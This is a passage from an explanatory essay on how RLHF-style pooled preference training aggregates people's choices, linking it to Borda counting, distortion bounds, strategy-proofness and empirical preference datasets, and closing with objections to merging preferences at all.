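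Even under that assumption, the pooled choices can favour the wrong answer. Suppose 60% of people prefer x by 0.2 and 40% prefer y by 5. People in the larger group choose x about 55% of the time, and people in the smaller group almost never do, so x gets about 33% of all choices and y wins. The sum rule also picks y, whose average advantage is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.88.

Multiplying all the differences by 10 makes everyone choose more consistently. The larger group now picks x 88% of the time. The smaller group was already choosing y almost every time, so its stronger preference adds hardly anything to y's share. x gets about 53% of the choices and wins, though y still has the higher sum, now by 18.8. With still larger differences, x's share approaches 60%, the share it would get in a majority vote.

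If people's choices are very noisy, by contrast, the chance of choosing x rises almost linearly with the difference in utility, and the pooled choices favour the same option as the sum of utilities. Thinking for longer would probably make people more consistent, so a machine that merged extrapolated preferences by pooling choices might get closer to majority rule the further it extrapolated.

Nobody can tell from the pooled choices alone whether this has happened, because x would also get 53% of the choices if everyone preferred it by 0.11, and the sum would then favour x. In their survey of this research, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that the problem affects every formula in which the chance of choosing x does not rise linearly with the difference in utility.

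### Scores and the Borda count

With more than two answers, pooled training ranks them in the same order as Borda counting, an old voting rule. When the scores fit the choices as well as possible, each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, because otherwise a higher or lower score would fit better. An answer with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by how often each one wins against a randomly drawn rival. Borda counting gives the same ranking because an answer's points depend on how many rivals each person places below it.

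Halpern and colleagues trace the central step to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating the results of tournaments. Several people rediscovered it, and in 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell restated the Borda result for RLHF. The result is exact if the developers have unlimited data and can give every answer any score.

We can apply it to Persons 1 to 3, whose preferences over A, B and C opened the discussion of the sum rule. The table gives each outcome's average win rate against the other two if all three people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model:

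| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1 | 52% | 58% | 40% |
| Everyone's utilities run from 0 to 10 | 63% | 58% | 29% |

Each person's preferences between gambles are the same in both rows, and only the noise in their choices differs. When people choose erratically, pooled training picks the compromise B, as the range-scaled sum does, but when they choose consistently, pooled training picks A, the majority's favourite.

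Like Borda counting, pooled training violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and everyone chooses without noise, so A scores higher. Then add a paraphrase of B that everyone finds slightly worse than B. A still wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against its paraphrase, an average of 70%, so B now scores higher. This matters for language models because they can produce any number of paraphrases. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to answers that have many near-copies. Someone then has to decide when two answers count as similar, just as someone has to decide how much each outcome counts in variance scaling.

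Real reward models also depart from Borda counting because they calculate all scores from the same limited set of parameters, so they cannot set each answer's score independently. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a simple model of this kind can violate the Pareto condition by scoring one answer above another that every annotator prefers. Changing the parameters to correct that pair would worsen the fit to many other comparisons. Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the scores, which discards the noise in annotators' choices, along with any evidence of how much people care.

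### How far the average can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the reward model as a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices, and they ask how badly real users can do when developers optimize for this imaginary one. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 5 means that people might get only a fifth of the average utility that was possible.

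To make averages meaningful, they assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone is equally noisy. The bounds therefore measure what developers can lose even after somebody has settled how to compare people. The number β describes how consistently people choose: someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1, and more than 99% of the time if β is 5. These are the results for large β:

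| Method | Distortion if the model may change freely | Distortion if it must stay close to its earlier behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, at most a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method with one choice per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

The last row holds because people's choices may not reveal which answer has the highest average utility. Suppose β is 10 and there are a thousand possible answers. One of them, y, has a utility of 1 for 1% of people, who value every other answer at 0. The remaining 99% value y at 0 and every other answer at 0.002. People in the large group choose another answer over y about 50.5% of the time, and people in the small group almost never do. Overall, each pair of answers splits the choices evenly, so the choices don't distinguish y from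 the rest. The average utility of y is 0.01 and that of every other answer is about 0.002, so a method that has to guess will almost certainly pick an answer with about a fifth of y's average utility.

The standard method requires the model to stay close to its earlier behaviour, and under that requirement RLHF does much worse than necessary. If some answers are especially likely to be paired together, RLHF's distortion can exceed any limit, whatever β is. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

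Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, looks not for scores but for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. For Kim, Lee and Max, whose majority preferences form a cycle, this mixture gives A, B and C equal chances. If one answer beats every other, the method always chooses it, so it would still pick x in the example where x gets 53% of the choices but y has the much higher total. Its worst case is as good as any method's can be, but it has no more information about how much people care.

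Some groups can also suffer large losses even when the average is good. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies distortion at the group level.

Developers could learn more by asking each person more than one question. With one choice per person, an even split between two options could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two equal groups strongly disagree. According to Halpern and colleagues, two choices per person are enough to tell such populations apart under certain assumptions. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel. But some people read faster than others, so response times have the same problem as the firing rates of neurons. We would still have to decide that equal speed means equal stakes.

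### Who gains by exaggerating

Developers can make the model always give the answer with the highest fitted score, or let it choose between answers with the probabilities that the scores imply. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study the second approach. They assume that each option has features, such as how long a patient has waited for a kidney, and that each person's utility is a weighted sum of these features.

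They prove that pooled training then has the same average effect on everyone as a lottery that, for each question, draws an annotator and copies the choice that annotator would make. The proof assumes that the questions people later ask resemble those in the training data. If annotators always choose the option they prefer, and each has the same chance of being drawn on every question, the lottery has the same expected effect as a random dictatorship, so it is strategy-proof.

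When choices are noisy, people can gain by exaggerating their preferences. Someone who prefers x by 0.2 picks it only 55% of the time, and so contributes little to x's chances. By picking x every time, they give it as much support as someone who prefers it by 5. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that claiming a stronger preference always helps, so however much someone exaggerates, exaggerating more would help further. This hardly feels like lying, since the person does prefer x. But if everyone did it, the choices would no longer contain any information about how much people care.

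Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a broader family of strategy-proof rules, in which the model decides each question by a separate vote and an extra vote for an option never makes that option less likely. Nobody gains by voting for the option they like less, because each vote affects only one question and a person's total utility is the sum over all questions. Gibbard's and Hylland's theorems don't exclude these rules, because those theorems assume that people can have almost any preferences over whole outcomes.

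However, deciding each question separately can leave everybody worse off, as happened when Kim, Lee and Max each lost more than they gained from the three proposals combined. A vote on each question ignores the size of the losses, which makes it strategy-proof here but also allows this outcome.

A random dictatorship has the same weakness. Its distortion has no upper limit, because a small group may care enormously about something that nearly everyone else slightly opposes. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that developers can reproduce a random dictatorship's average effects without holding an actual lottery, either exactly or as closely as they like, by using a single model that gives different answers with suitable probabilities.

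### Four sets of real choices

To see how much a random dictatorship loses in less extreme cases, Wojtowicz and colleagues used four existing collections of choices:

- Which of two patients should get a kidney. Each respondent made about 400 choices between patients described by five features.
- Which organization should get a food donation. Nineteen people with a stake in a food charity made 45 choices each.
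- Which group of characters should survive in a trolley problem. The choices come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment with millions of participants.
- Which of two language model answers is better. This set covers 2,387 annotators.

They estimated each person's utilities from that person's own choices, and found the policy with the highest total. They then calculated how much of that total an equal random dictatorship would lose, counting a coin flip on every question as zero. The table also shows how far ahead the more popular option was on average, and how often the estimated utilities predicted choices that the researchers had set aside:

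| Choices about | Average lead of the more popular option | Loss under random dictatorship | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 66 points | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Language model answers | 60 points | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 52 points | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The loss is smaller where people agree more. In the kidney and food data, people mostly disagreed about how much a feature matters, not about whether it counts for or against an option. Even so, a sixth to two fifths of the possible gain is a lot to give up for strategy-proofness.

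The figure for trolley problems is the least reliable. In a sample of 200 participants, the estimated utilities predicted choices barely better than guessing. They were also overconfident. Their logarithmic loss, a standard measure of error, was 1.005, whereas assigning a 50% probability every time would give 0.693. If the estimates exaggerate how strongly people feel, the total calculated from them is unreliable too.

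All four totals also depend on the hidden unit. The more consistently someone answers, the larger their estimated utilities and the more weight they get in the sum. In the kidney data, people who saw the same question again changed their answer 6.9% of the time. The experiment cannot show whether those who changed their answers more often cared less.

Calling the kidney and trolley totals welfare is also a stretch. The respondents were choosing what should happen to strangers, so nearly all of their preferences were external in Dworkin's sense. A high total means the policy matches the respondents' views about who should get a kidney, but it doesn't count the patients' own gains and losses.

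For the language model answers, some annotators did worse than they would have with coin flips. This happened under the policy with the highest total, under pooled training and under random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore tested a sum rule with a floor, which gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below a chosen level. Setting the floor at the coin-flip level needs no interpersonal comparison, because whether someone does better or worse than coin flips doesn't depend on the unit used to measure their utility. But the average fell as the floor rose, and protecting a few people with unusual preferences accounted for most of the drop. We need a common unit to say whether protecting them was worth the lower average.

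### Whether to merge preferences at all

Tan and colleagues accept that people's choices are useful evidence, but they reject the goal these methods share, which is for AI systems to satisfy the preferences of everyone added together.

Part of their case is that people's choices may not measure what developers need to know. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers shows how much people would enjoy the stories, but not whether copying them is acceptable. Tan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. Similarly, most annotators may fail to notice that a remark demeans a minority, so it may be better to ask the people it would hurt. These are good reasons not to treat every recorded choice as a vote on what should happen, but someone could accept them and still want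 to add up people's considered preferences.

Three further objections would apply even with perfect data:

- Adding utilities requires comparisons between people, and utility theory does not justify any. People may be unable to compare even some of their own options.
- One machine that planned everything for everyone would face an impossibly large calculation, as Austrian economists argued about central planning. Markets and other decentralized systems can sometimes do the same work with far less.
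- No company that could build such a machine has an incentive to make it impartial, and building it would concentrate enormous power.

The second and third objections are about how to pursue the goal. Tan and colleagues distinguish a standard for judging results from a procedure for making decisions. A machine that aimed at the highest total could leave most decisions to individuals and markets if that produced a higher total. The danger of concentrated power is a strong reason not to build the machine, but it would apply to almost any goal we gave it. Only the first objection is about whether the total is worth maximizing. Tan and colleagues accept some comparisons between people, agreeing that one person's severe illness should count for more than another's inconvenience from wearing a mask. But they think that such judgements need moral reasons, which no amount of data about choices provides.

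They would have people negotiate rules for each kind of AI system instead. Self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, and assistants would help their users without harming others. Where a system hardly affects anyone else, people who disagree could each use their own system. Developers can already do some of this by fitting separate reward models to groups or individuals, which avoids merging preferences as long as an answer affects only the person who asked.

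When a system affects many people, this approach needs some of the things it was meant to avoid. If a fair rule is one that benefits everybody, we need a fallback point, which is what each person would have had without the rule. If a fair rule is one that nobody could reasonably reject, we have to judge whose objection is stronger. The valley's residents can reasonably reject the boating lake because losing a home is worse than missing an afternoon on the water. This is an interpersonal comparison, but an easy one, and Tan and colleagues are probably right that people would agree on a list of such judgements sooner than on a single scale for everything.
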